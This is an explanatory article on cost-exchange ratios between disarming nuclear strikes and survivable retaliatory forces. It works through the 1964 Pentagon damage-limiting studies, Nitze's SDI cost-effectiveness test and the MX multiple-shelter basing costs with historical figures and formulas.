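# Cost-exchange ratios between disarming strikes and survivable nuclear forces

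## Retaliatory forces, disarming strikes and the cost-exchange ratio

A cost-exchange ratio compares what two rivals must spend to cancel each other's efforts. In nuclear strategy, the disarming side tries to destroy or neutralise the other state's nuclear weapons, and the retaliating side wants enough of its own to survive. The disarming side buys accurate warheads, satellites, interceptors and submarines that hunt other submarines. The retaliating side buys concrete, trucks, quiet propellers, decoys and more warheads. If the disarming side must spend five dollars on warheads to overcome each dollar of concrete, it will probably lose a long competition unless it is much richer than its rival.

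A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive such an attack. Damage limitation is the wider aim of reducing the harm from a second strike through counterforce, missile defence and shelters. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, contrast it with deterrence, which influences an adversary's choices by threatening harm it would not accept. Damage limitation is meant to protect a country if deterrence fails. In their example, the United States would attack China's nuclear forces on land and at sea, along with the command systems used to launch them, and then try to intercept any weapons China still launched.

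### How a nuclear force survives

A state can protect its nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them, moving them or buying more of them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (*International Security*, 2017) treats hiding and moving as one strategy, concealment, but the two differ enough in cost that it helps to consider them separately.

Silos protect missiles by hardening. A silo is an underground shaft of reinforced concrete that holds one missile under a heavy door. Satellites can photograph silos, so a silo survives only if the attacker's warheads miss or fall short of the force needed to crush it. Each silo is an aim point, a separate place that the attacker must hit to destroy what may be there. A weapon's kill probability is the chance that it destroys its target if it works. Lieber and Press estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead's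 chance of destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent by 2017.

That change has a large effect on costs. If shots are independent and each has kill probability k, a silo survives n of them with probability (1 − k)ⁿ. At k = 0.09, an attacker needs 25 warheads to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying one silo. At k = 0.9 it needs only one, while the cost of the silo's concrete is the same in both years.

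A larger missile force is harder to destroy if it gives the attacker more aim points than it has warheads to use. How well this works depends on how many warheads each side puts on its missiles. In *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense*, the economist Martin McGuire (1967) considered two states with dispersed, hardened missiles carrying one warhead each. The attacker has to use more than one missile for every missile it destroys, so striking first leaves it with the smaller force. MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target) reverse this because one missile can destroy two or more of the enemy's. McGuire saw in that a "potential for disastrous instability".

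A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. It has little armour against a nuclear blast, so it relies on movement to keep the attacker from knowing where it is. An attacker who knows only its rough location can barrage the whole area in which it must be. The launcher must also move before the attack begins. Glaser, in a policy brief for International Security, pointed out that China in peacetime kept its mobile missiles in garrisons, apart from their warheads, so in a crisis its crews would have had to fit the warheads and drive well away in time.

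SSBNs, nuclear-powered submarines armed with ballistic missiles, carry the best-hidden weapons. The ocean conceals an SSBN on patrol, but one in port is a single soft aim point with many warheads. Anti-submarine warfare, which means finding, following and destroying submarines, has at times been very successful. Lieber and Press write that during periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every deployed Soviet SSBN. Bombers, the remaining major type, are fragile on the ground and concentrated at a few bases, so they survive by taking off on warning or by already being in the air. They must then get past air defences.

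### Nearly everything against enough

A disarming strike that destroys nine-tenths of a large arsenal fails if the remaining tenth can wreck the attacker's cities. The retaliating side can therefore lose most of its weapons and still have a deterrent, provided it can deliver the rest. The journalist Richard Rovere once argued that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter even a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads. Albert Wohlstetter, in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, answered that Rovere had tacitly assumed the ten bombs would reach the aggressor. The bombers would not deter an attack if they could be destroyed on their runways.

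Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to destroy, in retaliation, 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American analysts calculated that 200 one-megaton warheads would be enough. Glaser and Fetter note that these estimates counted mainly blast. Later estimates that included fire were far lower, at about 70 one-megaton weapons to kill 20 per cent of the Soviet population and about 40 to kill 20 per cent of the American one.

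The Soviet arsenal eventually exceeded 10,000 strategic warheads, and the last figure, forty one-megaton warheads, is 0.4 per cent of 10,000. Many Soviet warheads were smaller than a megaton, so the real fraction would have been somewhat higher, but the United States would still have had to stop about 99 per cent of Soviet warheads to keep its losses below McNamara's threshold.

A disarming strike can leave some silos intact even when each warhead has a high kill probability. If an attacker sends two warheads, each with a 90 per cent kill probability, at each of 200 silos, every silo has a 1 per cent chance of surviving. On average two survive, and the chance that none does is about 13 per cent. These figures hold only if every warhead works and every missile is still in its silo when the warheads arrive.

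A small arsenal is more vulnerable to a disarming strike. Glaser and Fetter estimated that in 2016 China had about 45 missiles able to reach American cities, equivalent to 45 to 90 one-megaton warheads. Destroying half that force would have taken China below the Cold War standard, and they judged this well within American capability. China's force has grown considerably since.

The number of surviving warheads needed to deter an attack depends on a judgement about leaders, which McNamara's threshold did not settle. Glaser and Fetter explain that he set it largely at the point where additional warheads began to add little further damage. He did not base it on any study of what Soviet leaders would tolerate. If the loss of two cities would deter a leader, far fewer warheads need to survive than the 1960s figures imply, and a disarming strike becomes correspondingly harder.

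### What the ratio measures

Suppose the retaliating side spends an extra sum r on survivability, which raises the number of warheads it can expect to land after an attack, and the disarming side then spends d to return that number to its original level. The cost-exchange ratio is d divided by r, the amount the disarming side must spend to cancel each dollar the retaliating side spends on survivability. A ratio above 1 favours the retaliating side, and a ratio below 1 favours the disarming side. Exact restoration can seldom be computed, and the National Academies' *Post-Cold War Conflict Deterrence* (1997) uses the looser standard of "a similar magnitude of damage".

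Much writing on missile defence inverts this ratio. A common version divides the cost of getting one more warhead through a defence by the cost of stopping it, so a ratio below 1 favours the warhead's owner. Others keep the same order as here. The astrophysicists George Field and David Spergel, in *Cost of space-based laser ballistic missile defense* (1986), divide the defence's cost of destroying a missile by the offence's cost of deploying another one. A ratio such as "three to one" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which side's cost is the numerator.

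The words "offence" and "defence" are also confusing. In the missile-defence literature, the offence is whoever owns the missiles, even if those missiles would be launched only in retaliation, and the defence is whoever owns the interceptors, even if that state fired first. McGuire called the terms misleading in 1967 for much the same reason, since a state can strike an enemy's missiles and count the striking force as defensive. "Disarming side" and "retaliating side" refer to the same sides whichever weapon is under discussion.

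### Fixed costs and the next target

The marginal cost-exchange ratio covers the next dollar spent, while the total ratio covers all the dollars spent. The two can favor opposite sides because some costs are fixed (a satellite network costs the same whether it watches ten launchers or a hundred) and others recur with every target (each additional launcher takes at least one more warhead to destroy).

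In a hypothetical case, the disarming side spends 100 units of money on a surveillance network and then 1 unit to destroy each target. The retaliating side spends 3 units on each target it adds. The marginal ratio is 1/3, or about 0.33, regardless of the number of targets. With N targets, the total ratio is (100 + N)/(3N).

| Targets | Retaliating side has spent | Disarming side has spent | Total ratio | Marginal ratio |
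|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 110 | 3.67 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 150 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 1,200 | 500 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The disarming side has spent more than its rival if there are fewer than 50 targets, and less if there are more than 50. The total ratio matters most before the network is built, when the disarming side is deciding whether to compete at all. Once the network exists, its 100 units have already been spent, and the marginal ratio determines what each side should buy next. A retaliating side that responds by adding more of the same targets will spend 3 units for every 1 it forces its rival to spend.

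The retaliating side can also buy decoys or jamming. If it can make a decoy for 0.25 units that the disarming side's sensor network cannot tell from a real target, the disarming side still pays 1 unit to destroy it, and the marginal ratio rises to 4. If it spends 20 units on jamming and the disarming side needs 60 to restore the network's view, the ratio is 3. A cost-exchange ratio therefore applies to a particular measure and a particular response to it, and anyone claiming that "the ratio" favours one side should specify both.

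Real costs also don't stay constant at 1 and 3. McGuire assumed that each side's returns diminish as it spends more. This is usually the case, because the last few targets are the hardest to find and the best hiding places fill up first. The retaliating side has fixed costs of its own, such as the design of a new class of submarine. The ratio also leaves out the adaptation lag, which is the time between a new threat becoming visible and the fielding of an answer to it. Even an answer that costs a tenth as much as the threat gives no protection in the years before it is fielded.

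### Where the ratio came from

The cost-exchange ratio comes from the missile-defence debates of the 1960s, when American officials were considering interceptors around their cities and had to ask what the Soviet Union would pay to overwhelm them. *Damage Limiting* (1964), a Pentagon study by the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, compared "defense/offense cost ratios" for the two countries, using costs of $400 million per radar installation and $1.25 million per interceptor.

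The idea returned as a formal test in the 1980s. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles. In February 1985 his arms-control adviser, Paul Nitze, said that any defence it produced must be survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". The concern, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported, was that an extra warhead could be cheaper to build than an extra interceptor. A defence passes Nitze's test when its marginal ratio, as defined above, is below 1. Reagan adopted the wording as policy that May in the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). According to Costlow's *A Curious Criterion* (2022), Nitze widened the test in 1986 to count the cost of countermeasures as well as extra missiles. Costlow objects to rejecting missile defences solely because they fail the test.

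Fixed costs soon complicated Nitze's test. By January 1987 the Pentagon wanted to deploy a first layer of 210 satellites, each carrying 10 interceptors, with up to 1,000 more interceptors on the ground, at a rough cost of $32 billion to $60 billion. That is between $10 million and $19 million for each of 3,100 interceptors, but the total also pays for sensors that any additional interceptor would share. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger feared that critics would use the test to defeat any first deployment, since a comparison of one interceptor with one warhead does not account well for initial fixed costs. Tobey and Steiner, members of the National Security Council staff, called the concern legitimate in their memorandum *SDI Briefing*. They still advised keeping the test, because dropping it would invite the charge that the programme encouraged the Soviet Union to build more missiles,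 and they settled on deleting the specific cost comparisons from the policy guidance.

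## How the Pentagon calculated the ratio in 1964

A small team under Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, wrote *Damage Limiting*, the January 1964 study for the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) recalled leaving a larger Pentagon group that had 18 questions about nuclear forces and no method for answering them. Several of the questions were about limiting the damage from a Soviet attack. Kent wanted to treat those as one problem, and his superior, Harold Brown, told him to do the study himself.

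The team asked how much the United States would have to spend, and on what, to keep a chosen share of its industry standing after a Soviet attack. It then asked how much more the United States would have to spend to preserve that share if the Soviet Union bought more missiles. This gives the marginal ratio, with the United States as the disarming side, so a figure above 1 favours the Soviet Union.

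### The model and its inputs

The study described the forces that the United States and the Soviet Union might have in 1970. The United States could buy fallout shelters, missile interceptors, bomber interceptors, and land-based Minuteman intercontinental missiles to fire at Soviet missiles still in their silos. Only the Minutemen would destroy Soviet missiles before launch. The team priced all four together because the United States would have to stop any missile that survived the Minutemen over its cities, or accept the damage, and the cost of stopping it determines how many Minutemen are worth firing.

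The team measured success by the surviving percentage of American manufacturing value added, a standard measure of industrial capacity. If everyone had fallout shelters, about 75 per cent of the population survived when 70 per cent of industry did. The model was parametric, so the team varied its assumptions and plotted the results as curves in 29 graphs rather than forecasting a particular war.

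| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of one reliable Minuteman over five years | $12 million |
| Cost of one deployed Soviet missile | $20 million |
| Chance that a Soviet missile works | 0.8 |
| Cost of one reliable Soviet missile | $25 million |
| Chance that a reliable Minuteman destroys its aim point | 0.6 |
| Soviet missiles in known silos | 500, three to an aim point |
| Soviet missiles the United States cannot target | 100 or 250 |

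The untargetable missiles stood for those on submarines and any on land whose location American intelligence did not know.

Instead of destroying a missile in its silo, the United States could try to stop it near its target, which the study called terminal defence. The cost of offsetting one more reliable Soviet missile this way hardly changed with the size of the attack, but it rose steeply with the share of industry the United States wanted to save. It was $80 million to save 50 per cent, $140 million for 60 per cent, $260 million for 70 per cent and $500 million for 80 per cent. The team assumed that Soviet planners knew where the interceptors were and would hit undefended cities first. To save a larger share, the United States would have had to build the same costly radars around smaller and smaller cities.

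The Soviet Union paid $25 million for each reliable missile, so terminal defence alone had a ratio of 5.6 to 1 at 60 per cent surviving and more than 10 to 1 at 70 per cent. The United States could come close to matching Soviet spending only by destroying many of the missiles first.

### The price of the next shot

The first Minuteman fired at a silo has a 0.6 chance of destroying it. The second matters only if the first failed, so it adds 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The third adds 0.096. In general the nth shot adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, where p is the kill probability. If each reliable Minuteman costs c, and the aim point holds m missiles of which a fraction r would have worked, then the nth shot costs

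c / (m × r × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹)

for each reliable missile it destroys. The factor r is there because destroying a missile that would have failed anyway saves nothing. The study's inputs give these costs, in millions of dollars:

| Shot at the same aim point | One missile per aim point | Three missiles per aim point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 25 | 8 |
| 2nd | 62.5 | 21 |
| 3rd | 156 | 52 |
| 4th | 391 | 130 |
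| 5th | 977 | 326 |

The team divided the budget by equalising marginal costs, which means moving money from interceptors to Minutemen as long as the next Minuteman removes a missile more cheaply than terminal defence would. Suppose each silo holds one missile and the goal is to save 70 per cent of industry. Terminal defence then costs $260 million per missile. The third shot at a silo costs $156 million per missile removed and the fourth costs $391 million, so the United States stops at three. If the goal is 60 per cent, terminal defence costs $140 million and the third shot is slightly too expensive. The team's own curves reached a maximum of 3.3 reliable Minutemen per aim point with one missile at each, and 4 with three missiles at each, which is close to what the formula gives.

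In one worked example, the Soviet Union had 500 missiles in shared silos and 250 that the United States could not target. The cheapest way to save 60 per cent of industry cost $28.1 billion: $14.3 billion for missile interceptors, $7.4 billion for Minuteman missiles to strike the silos, $5.8 billion for shelters and $0.6 billion for bomber defences.

Air Force officers disagreed about the kill probability. Kent recalled a two-star general who wanted the plans to provide two Minutemen per Soviet silo and defended this by insisting that the kill probability was 0.9, not 0.6. Kent pointed out that the higher figure weakened the general's case. If each missile has a kill probability of p, a second missile raises the chance of destroying the silo by p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p is 0.6 but only 0.09 when p is 0.9. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, opened the meeting on the dispute by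 announcing that he intended to demote Kent to colonel, but he left without doing so.

Kent was right about the second shot, but a disarming strike would still have been much cheaper with a kill probability of 0.9 than with one of 0.6. Two shots at 0.9 cost $24 million per silo and destroy 99 per cent of the silos, while three shots at 0.6 cost $36 million per silo and destroy 94 per cent.

These costs assume that the silos are full when the Minutemen arrive. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's nuclear planning, argued that the United States would not strike first, so most Soviet missiles would already have left. Kent answered that one Minuteman per silo was worth buying even if only a fifth of the silos were still occupied. At that occupancy the first shot costs $125 million per reliable missile destroyed, which is five times the figure in the table but still less than the $140 million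 for terminal defence at 60 per cent surviving. Enthoven and Brown accepted one Minuteman per silo.

### Spreading missiles out and hiding them

The Soviet Union could raise every cost in the table by putting each missile in a separate silo. The team computed the ratios with and without this change for a $15 billion Soviet force of 750 missiles, 250 of which could not be targeted.

| Industry surviving | Marginal ratio, three per aim point | Marginal ratio, one per aim point | Total ratio, three per aim point | Total ratio, one per aim point |
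|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The formula accounts for most of the change in the marginal ratio. Suppose the Soviet Union adds one missile in its own silo for $20 million, and the United States wants to keep 60 per cent of its industry. The United States fires two Minutemen at the silo, which cost $24 million. The silo has a 0.16 chance of surviving, so terminal defence must stop an average of 0.13 of a reliable missile, which costs about $18 million. The American total is $42 million and the ratio is 2.1. If the Soviet Union instead adds three missiles at one aim point for $60 million, the United States fires four Minutemen and spends about $57 million in total, for a ratio of 0.94. The match is worse at 70 per cent surviving, where the same arithmetic gives 2.5 and 1.1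 and the published ratios are 3.0 and 0.9. Kent recalled that his analysts measured the slopes of their curves with a ruler, so differences of this size aren't surprising.

A note in *Damage Limiting* compares $65 billion for separate silos with $27 billion for shared ones, both at 70 per cent of industry surviving. The $27 billion is almost certainly an error, and it makes the effect of dispersal look much larger. The study's table for shared silos gives $27 billion for 60 per cent and $49 billion for 70 per cent. Dividing $49 billion and $65 billion by the $15 billion Soviet cost gives 3.3 and 4.3, the published total ratios.

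The study also left out the cost of the extra silos, using the same price of $20 million a missile whether or not the Soviet Union dispersed its force. Dispersing 500 missiles from 167 aim points to 500 raises the American cost by $16 billion, or about $48 million for each added aim point. If each extra silo had cost the Soviet Union as much as a complete missile, $20 million, the ratio for the move would still have been 2.4 to 1. Dispersal was therefore good value at any plausible silo cost, although the table wrongly implies that it was free.

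Hiding Soviet missiles raised American costs more than dispersing them did. A Minuteman could not destroy a missile whose position was unknown, so the United States would have to stop each hidden missile by terminal defence. Saving 70 per cent of industry would cost $22 billion against 100 hidden missiles and $49 billion against 250. Saving 60 per cent would cost $11 billion and $27 billion. At the study's price of $20 million per hidden missile, the additional 150 would cost the Soviet Union $3 billion and the United States $27 billion at the 70 per cent goal, a ratio of 9 to 1. Submarines cost more than silos, but even at three times the price the ratio would have been 3 to 1.

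The untargetable force also explains why the total ratio for shared silos can be 3.3 when the marginal ratio is 0.9. The United States must in effect pay a fixed cost to offset the 250 hidden missiles before it can compete over the silos, where marginal costs are roughly even.

The Soviet Union had much less reason to build a disarming force of its own. A reliable Soviet missile cost about twice as much as a Minuteman, and each Minuteman already had its own silo. The team assumed a kill probability of 0.6 for Soviet missiles, which it thought too generous, and a reliability of 0.75 for American missiles. On those figures, a first shot cost the Soviet Union $56 million for each working Minuteman destroyed, while Soviet interceptors could offset one for $75 million if 60 per cent of Soviet industry was to survive. If the United States aimed only half its Minutemen at cities, half of the Soviet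 shots would go to silos whose missiles did not threaten cities, and the cost would double to $111 million. Soviet missiles could not reach the Polaris submarines. The team concluded that the cheapest Soviet policy was to build shelters and interceptors and spend nothing on attacking Minuteman silos.

### What the September study changed

After seeing the early results, McNamara ordered a larger study. The armed services and the civil-defence office each analysed their own part, and the results went into the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (8 September 1964). It added Soviet missile submarines, the forces that would hunt them, and long-range interceptors against bombers. It measured outcomes by the percentage of the population that survived. It also measured Soviet strength in thousands of pounds of missile payload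 (kilopounds), because the Soviet Union could now choose how large to make its missiles.

The choice of size matters because large missiles carry payload cheaply. The team fitted the cost of a Soviet missile carrying W kilopounds as $10 million × W^0.4, so eight times the payload cost only 2.3 times as much. But a fixed budget buys fewer large missiles, which leaves the attacker with fewer aim points to cover. If the budget buys N missiles, the total payload is proportional to N^−1.5. An American attack with R reliable warheads leaves a fraction (1 − p)^(R/N) of it. The product of the two is largest when

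(R/N) × ln(1/(1 − p)) = 1.5

The surviving fraction is then e^−1.5, or 22 per cent, regardless of the size of the American force or its kill probability. At a kill probability of 0.6, R/N, the number of American warheads per aim point, is 1.6. The team reported both figures. If the United States buys more warheads, the best Soviet response is to build more, smaller missiles until the United States again has only 1.6 warheads for each.

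The size of the missiles the Soviet Union bought affected how much of its force would survive an attack. Against 1,000 reliable American warheads, a $12 billion Soviet force of 6-kilopound missiles would have about 700 kilopounds left. The same money spent on 30-kilopound missiles would leave 400.

The optimum also gives a ratio for silos alone. If the United States spent $2 billion on weapons to attack silos, the Soviet Union needed $6 billion of missiles for 1,000 kilopounds to survive. If the United States spent $10 billion, the Soviet Union needed $18 billion. An extra $8 billion of American spending therefore offset an extra $12 billion of Soviet spending, a ratio of 0.67 in favour of the disarming side. But 1,000 kilopounds is the payload of 250 ten-megaton warheads, which the United States still had to stop over its cities.

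The full ratios include that cost. These are four of the twelve Soviet forces that the team priced, in billions of dollars:

| Soviet spending on silo missiles / submarines / bombers | US cost, 70% of population surviving | Total ratio | US cost, 85% surviving | Total ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 0 / 0 | 13.1 | 1.09 | 25.7 | 2.1 |
| 24 / 0 / 0 | 31.2 | 1.30 | 52.0 | 2.2 |
| 12 / 16 / 9 | 31.4 | 0.85 | 51.6 | 1.4 |
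| 24 / 16 / 9 | 47.4 | 0.97 | 77.0 | 1.6 |

Across all twelve, the total ratio ran from about 0.75 to 1.5 at 70 per cent surviving and from 1.2 to 2.2 at 85 per cent. These ratios are lower than January's, partly because saving 70 per cent of the population is easier than saving 70 per cent of industry. The team also assumed that the United States could find and sink many Soviet submarines, which had counted as untargetable in January. The marginal ratios were less favourable to the United States. The fourth force in the table is the third plus $12 billion of silo missiles. Those missiles raised the American cost by $16 billion at 70 per cent surviving and by $25.4 billion at 85 per cent, for ratios of 1.3 and 2.1.

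The accounting also favoured the United States. It left out money spent through fiscal year 1965, except on missile procurement, and the United States already owned many of the ships and aircraft it would use. Under this accounting, if each country spent 1.5 times as much on limiting damage as the other spent on causing it, 84 per cent of Americans and 57 per cent of Soviet citizens would survive. The team then counted the past spending, priced the American forces as new purchases and removed the American anti-submarine forces, because it had given the Soviet Union none. With these changes, 78 per cent of Americans and 67 per cent of Soviet citizens would survive.

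### What the calculations left out

Both studies calculated expected values from single estimates of cost and performance, without assigning probabilities to them. The September team tested some of these estimates and found that doubling the cost of any one type of American force raised the total cost by at most 25 per cent, because the United States could buy more of the others. Changing who fired first affected the results much more. Against the fourth force in the table, with $54.5 billion of American spending, 80 per cent of Americans survived if the United States hit the silos before the missiles left, but 56 per cent survived if the Soviet Union fired everything at American cities first. In a population of about 210 million, the difference is about 50 million people.

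The Soviet prices were also estimates, based on what American manufacturers would have charged for similar weapons. The model assumed a Soviet planner who spent money more efficiently than the real one seemed to. The Soviet missile force in the Air Force's high estimate for 1975 would have cost about $20 billion, but the model's planner could get the same result for $12 billion. This assumption made the disarming side's prospects look worse than they would be against a less efficient opponent.

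Two other omissions favoured the disarming side. The September study had no data on interceptors that defend silos, and it dropped mobile missiles because the only design the Air Force submitted was too expensive. It also left out MIRVs on large land-based missiles, though it noted that they would pose a serious threat to silos. MIRVs would lower c in the formula because one missile could attack several aim points.

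Using cities as the measure affects what every ratio means. The studies give the cost of 60, 70 or 85 per cent survival, and the ratio changes by a factor of two or more between those goals. They do not estimate how many surviving Soviet warheads would have deterred an American president from starting a war.

### How McNamara used it

In his memoir, Kent wrote that the published September ratios, 0.8 at 70 per cent surviving and 1.7 at 90 per cent, were too low because they relied on the official rouble-dollar exchange rate. He gave his team's corrected figures as about 2 to 1 and probably 6 to 1, and said McNamara saw them. His explanation doesn't fit the September study, which states that it priced Soviet weapons in dollars as if American manufacturers had built them. Kent was writing more than forty years later and had lost many of the graphs, so the higher figures rest on his memory.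 Even the published ratios exceeded 1 at 85 per cent surviving for every Soviet force in the study.

By Kent's account, McNamara concluded that this was a race the United States would probably not win and should avoid. He observed that critics of any damage-limiting programme would point out that 70 per cent survival meant some 60 million dead. He proposed negotiating with the Soviet Union to restrict nationwide missile defences, which the two countries did by treaty in 1972. The Pentagon's main annual statement of nuclear strategy included measures for limiting damage in 1963. Kent noted that the 1964 version omitted them, and he credited the study for the change.

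The September study's summary was more hopeful, concluding that the United States could keep a significant ability to limit damage "within reasonable costs and with appropriate choices". McNamara was also changing his position before Kent's team reported. According to the chapter *Assured Destruction* in *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, he turned abruptly during 1963 from a policy of avoiding cities to threatening them, because he thought that damage limitation confused the deterrent message. An official evaluation published by the National Security Archive had found in 1962 that the United States would remain superior after a general war, but the 1963 evaluation found no such advantage. The dates suggest that Kent's ratios supported a decision McNamara had largely made, and that their main new effect was to turn him against interceptors around cities.

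## Silos, shelters and decoys: the cost of adding aim points

The January 1964 study assumed that every Soviet silo held at least one missile. A state can also build more silos than it has missiles and conceal which ones are full. If a missile may be in any of 23 shelters, an attacker who cannot tell which must hit all 23 or accept that the missile may well survive. This is often called a shell game, after the street swindle with a pea under one of three shells. The retaliating side pays for concrete and dummies, and the disarming side pays for warheads. For each added shelter, the marginal ratio is

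(warheads per shelter × cost per warhead) / cost per shelter

If a shelter costs $2 million, a warhead costs $3 million and the attacker sends one warhead to each shelter, the ratio is 1.5, which favours the retaliating side. Sending two warheads to each shelter doubles the ratio, although the second destroys much less than the first, as the 1964 calculations showed. The number of missiles doesn't appear in the formula because an attacker that cannot tell empty shelters from full ones must spend as much on attacking each.

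### The MX and its 4,600 shelters

The most developed plan of this kind was for the MX, an American intercontinental missile with ten warheads. Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten American silos. *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing* (Soule and Davison, 1979), a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) paper, reported that the Soviet Union was expected to be able to destroy more than 90 per cent of the American land-based force by the early to middle 1980s. In autumn 1979 the Carter administration chose to spread 200 MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah, a scheme called multiple protective shelters.

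Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) described the layout in *MX Missile Basing* (1981). Each missile had its own cluster of 23 shelters, spaced about a mile apart, with 22 decoys, a maintenance building and one very large truck. The truck would shuffle the missile and decoys around the cluster so that Soviet observers could not locate the missile.

The Soviet Union would have had to fire 4,600 warheads to attack every missile in a force carrying 2,000 warheads, or 2.3 for each American warhead. A single hit on an MX in an ordinary silo would have destroyed ten warheads. If the Soviet Union had discovered which shelters held missiles, it would have needed only 200 warheads to attack the whole force, or 0.1 for each American warhead.

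The 2.3 assumes that every Soviet warhead works. OTA assumed that 85 per cent would, and that the United States wanted 100 missiles to survive. With M missiles, 23M shelters and W attacking warheads, no more than one to a shelter, the expected number of survivors is

M − 0.85 × W / 23

The planned 200 missiles would therefore meet the goal only against up to about 2,700 warheads. OTA projected that if the Soviet build-up of the 1970s continued, 6,000 to 7,000 Soviet warheads would be available for the attack by 1990 and up to 12,000 by 1995. With 7,000 warheads, the Soviets would fire at some shelters twice, and only about 17 of the 200 missiles would survive. For 100 to survive that attack, the United States would need about 360 missiles in 8,250 shelters. Against 12,000 warheads, it would need 550 missiles in 12,500 shelters.

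In this case, the fixed costs fell on the retaliating side. The Soviet Union already had thousands of warheads, and a system with far fewer shelters than that would protect very little. Soule and Davison estimated that preserving 500 warheads would cost $31 billion in 1980 dollars, and preserving 2,000 would cost $41 billion. Most of the money would therefore go toward building enough shelters for the system to begin working.

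### The price of one more shelter

OTA and the CBO estimated the cost of several ways to enlarge the system. Dividing the added cost of each by the number of extra Soviet warheads it would absorb gives a break-even price per warhead. If an extra Soviet warhead cost more than that, the marginal ratio was above 1 and favoured the United States.

| Estimate (1980 dollars) | Shelters added | Missiles added | Added cost | Cost per added shelter | Extra Soviet warheads absorbed | Break-even price per Soviet warhead |
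|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, 1979 | 5,500 | 0 | up to $14 billion | $2.5 million | 4,500 | $3.1 million |
| CBO, 1981 | 4,940 | 85 | $17 billion | $3.4 million | 5,000 | $3.4 million |
| OTA, 1981 | 4,250 | 190 | $18.2 billion | $4.3 million | 5,000 | $3.6 million |

The 1979 estimate is for shelters without the extra missiles, and for vertical shelters, which were cheaper than the horizontal ones later chosen. The two 1981 estimates include the missiles, which explains most of the difference in cost per shelter. The break-even prices differ much less.

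The cost of a Soviet warhead is the weak part of the comparison. The General Accounting Office (GAO), in *The MX Weapon System* (1981), reported the Pentagon's conclusion that the United States could match any Soviet build-up. That conclusion rested partly on the premise that a shelter would cost no more than a Soviet warhead, but GAO gave no dollar figure for the warhead. If both cost about $2.5 million, the ratios for the table's three enlargements are between 0.7 and 0.8. This gives the Soviet Union a slight advantage, because the United States also had to buy missiles or because the Soviet Union did not need to hit every shelter to reduce the survivors to 100. The Pentagon's premise therefore supports something close to parity, and the United States would have had the advantage only if a Soviet warhead cost well over $3 million.

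Extra warheads could also be cheap. The Soviet Union could replace the few large warheads on an existing missile with many small ones, paying for the warheads but not for more missiles or silos. Soule and Davison estimated that 820 Soviet missiles carrying 5,928 warheads could carry about 15,000 if each warhead had a yield of 200 kilotons. Their estimates show how the cost of preserving 1,000 American warheads would depend on the Soviet response:

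| Soviet force of multiple-warhead missiles | Warheads | Cost of the American system (1980 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to 550 missiles by a stricter treaty | 3,900 | $27 billion |
| 820 missiles, no response to MX | 5,928 | $35 billion |
| 820 missiles, the most warheads SALT II allowed | 8,200 | $41 billion |
| 1,400 missiles, no special effort to add warheads | 9,100 | $45 billion |
| 820 missiles with many small warheads | 15,000 | $48 billion |
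| 1,400 missiles with many small warheads | 23,000 | $63 billion |

SALT II, the arms-control treaty that the two countries signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, would have limited the Soviet Union to 820 multiple-warhead land-based missiles with ten warheads on each. Breaking only the second limit would have added 9,000 warheads to the no-response force and $13 billion to the American cost, or $1.4 million per warhead. That is less than half of the break-even prices above, probably because a smaller warhead is less likely to crush a hardened shelter. Even so, there is a good chance that the Soviet Union could have added a small warhead to an existing missile for less than $1.4 million.

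GAO reported Air Force estimates that, without the treaty, the shelter system would cost $13 billion to $31 billion more against a moderate threat. OTA thought that continued Soviet growth into the 1990s could push the total as high as $80 billion, including ten years of operation. A limit on Soviet warheads would therefore have saved more than any plausible reduction in the cost of concrete, and OTA's chapter *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* said that shelters placed "a very high premium" on getting one.

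Construction would also have been slow. At the planned 100 shelters a month, the United States would have reached 8,250 around 1992, by which time the Soviet Union might have had enough warheads to overwhelm them. OTA calculated that building 2,000 a year from 1986 would have reached the necessary number in 1991, but the United States would have had to commit to that rate by 1983 or 1984, before it knew what the Soviet Union was building.

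### Defending the shelters

A small missile defence could raise the number of warheads per shelter in the formula. The Low Altitude Defense System (LoADS or LoAD) was a proposed set of short-range interceptors and radars, small enough to hide in one of the shelters. It would shoot down the first warhead aimed at the shelter that held the MX and ignore those aimed at decoys. Because the Soviet Union would not know which shelter held the missile, it would have to send two warheads to every shelter in the cluster.

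The CBO's cheapest defended system for the 1990 threat had 225 missiles, 225 defence units and 5,370 shelters. Sending a second warhead to every shelter would have required 5,370 more Soviet warheads, or about 24 for each defence unit. OTA estimated that LoADS could meet the 1990 threat for an additional $10 billion to $15 billion, compared with $15 billion to $20 billion for more shelters and missiles. The CBO estimated that the whole system would cost $44 billion with defences and $49 billion without them.

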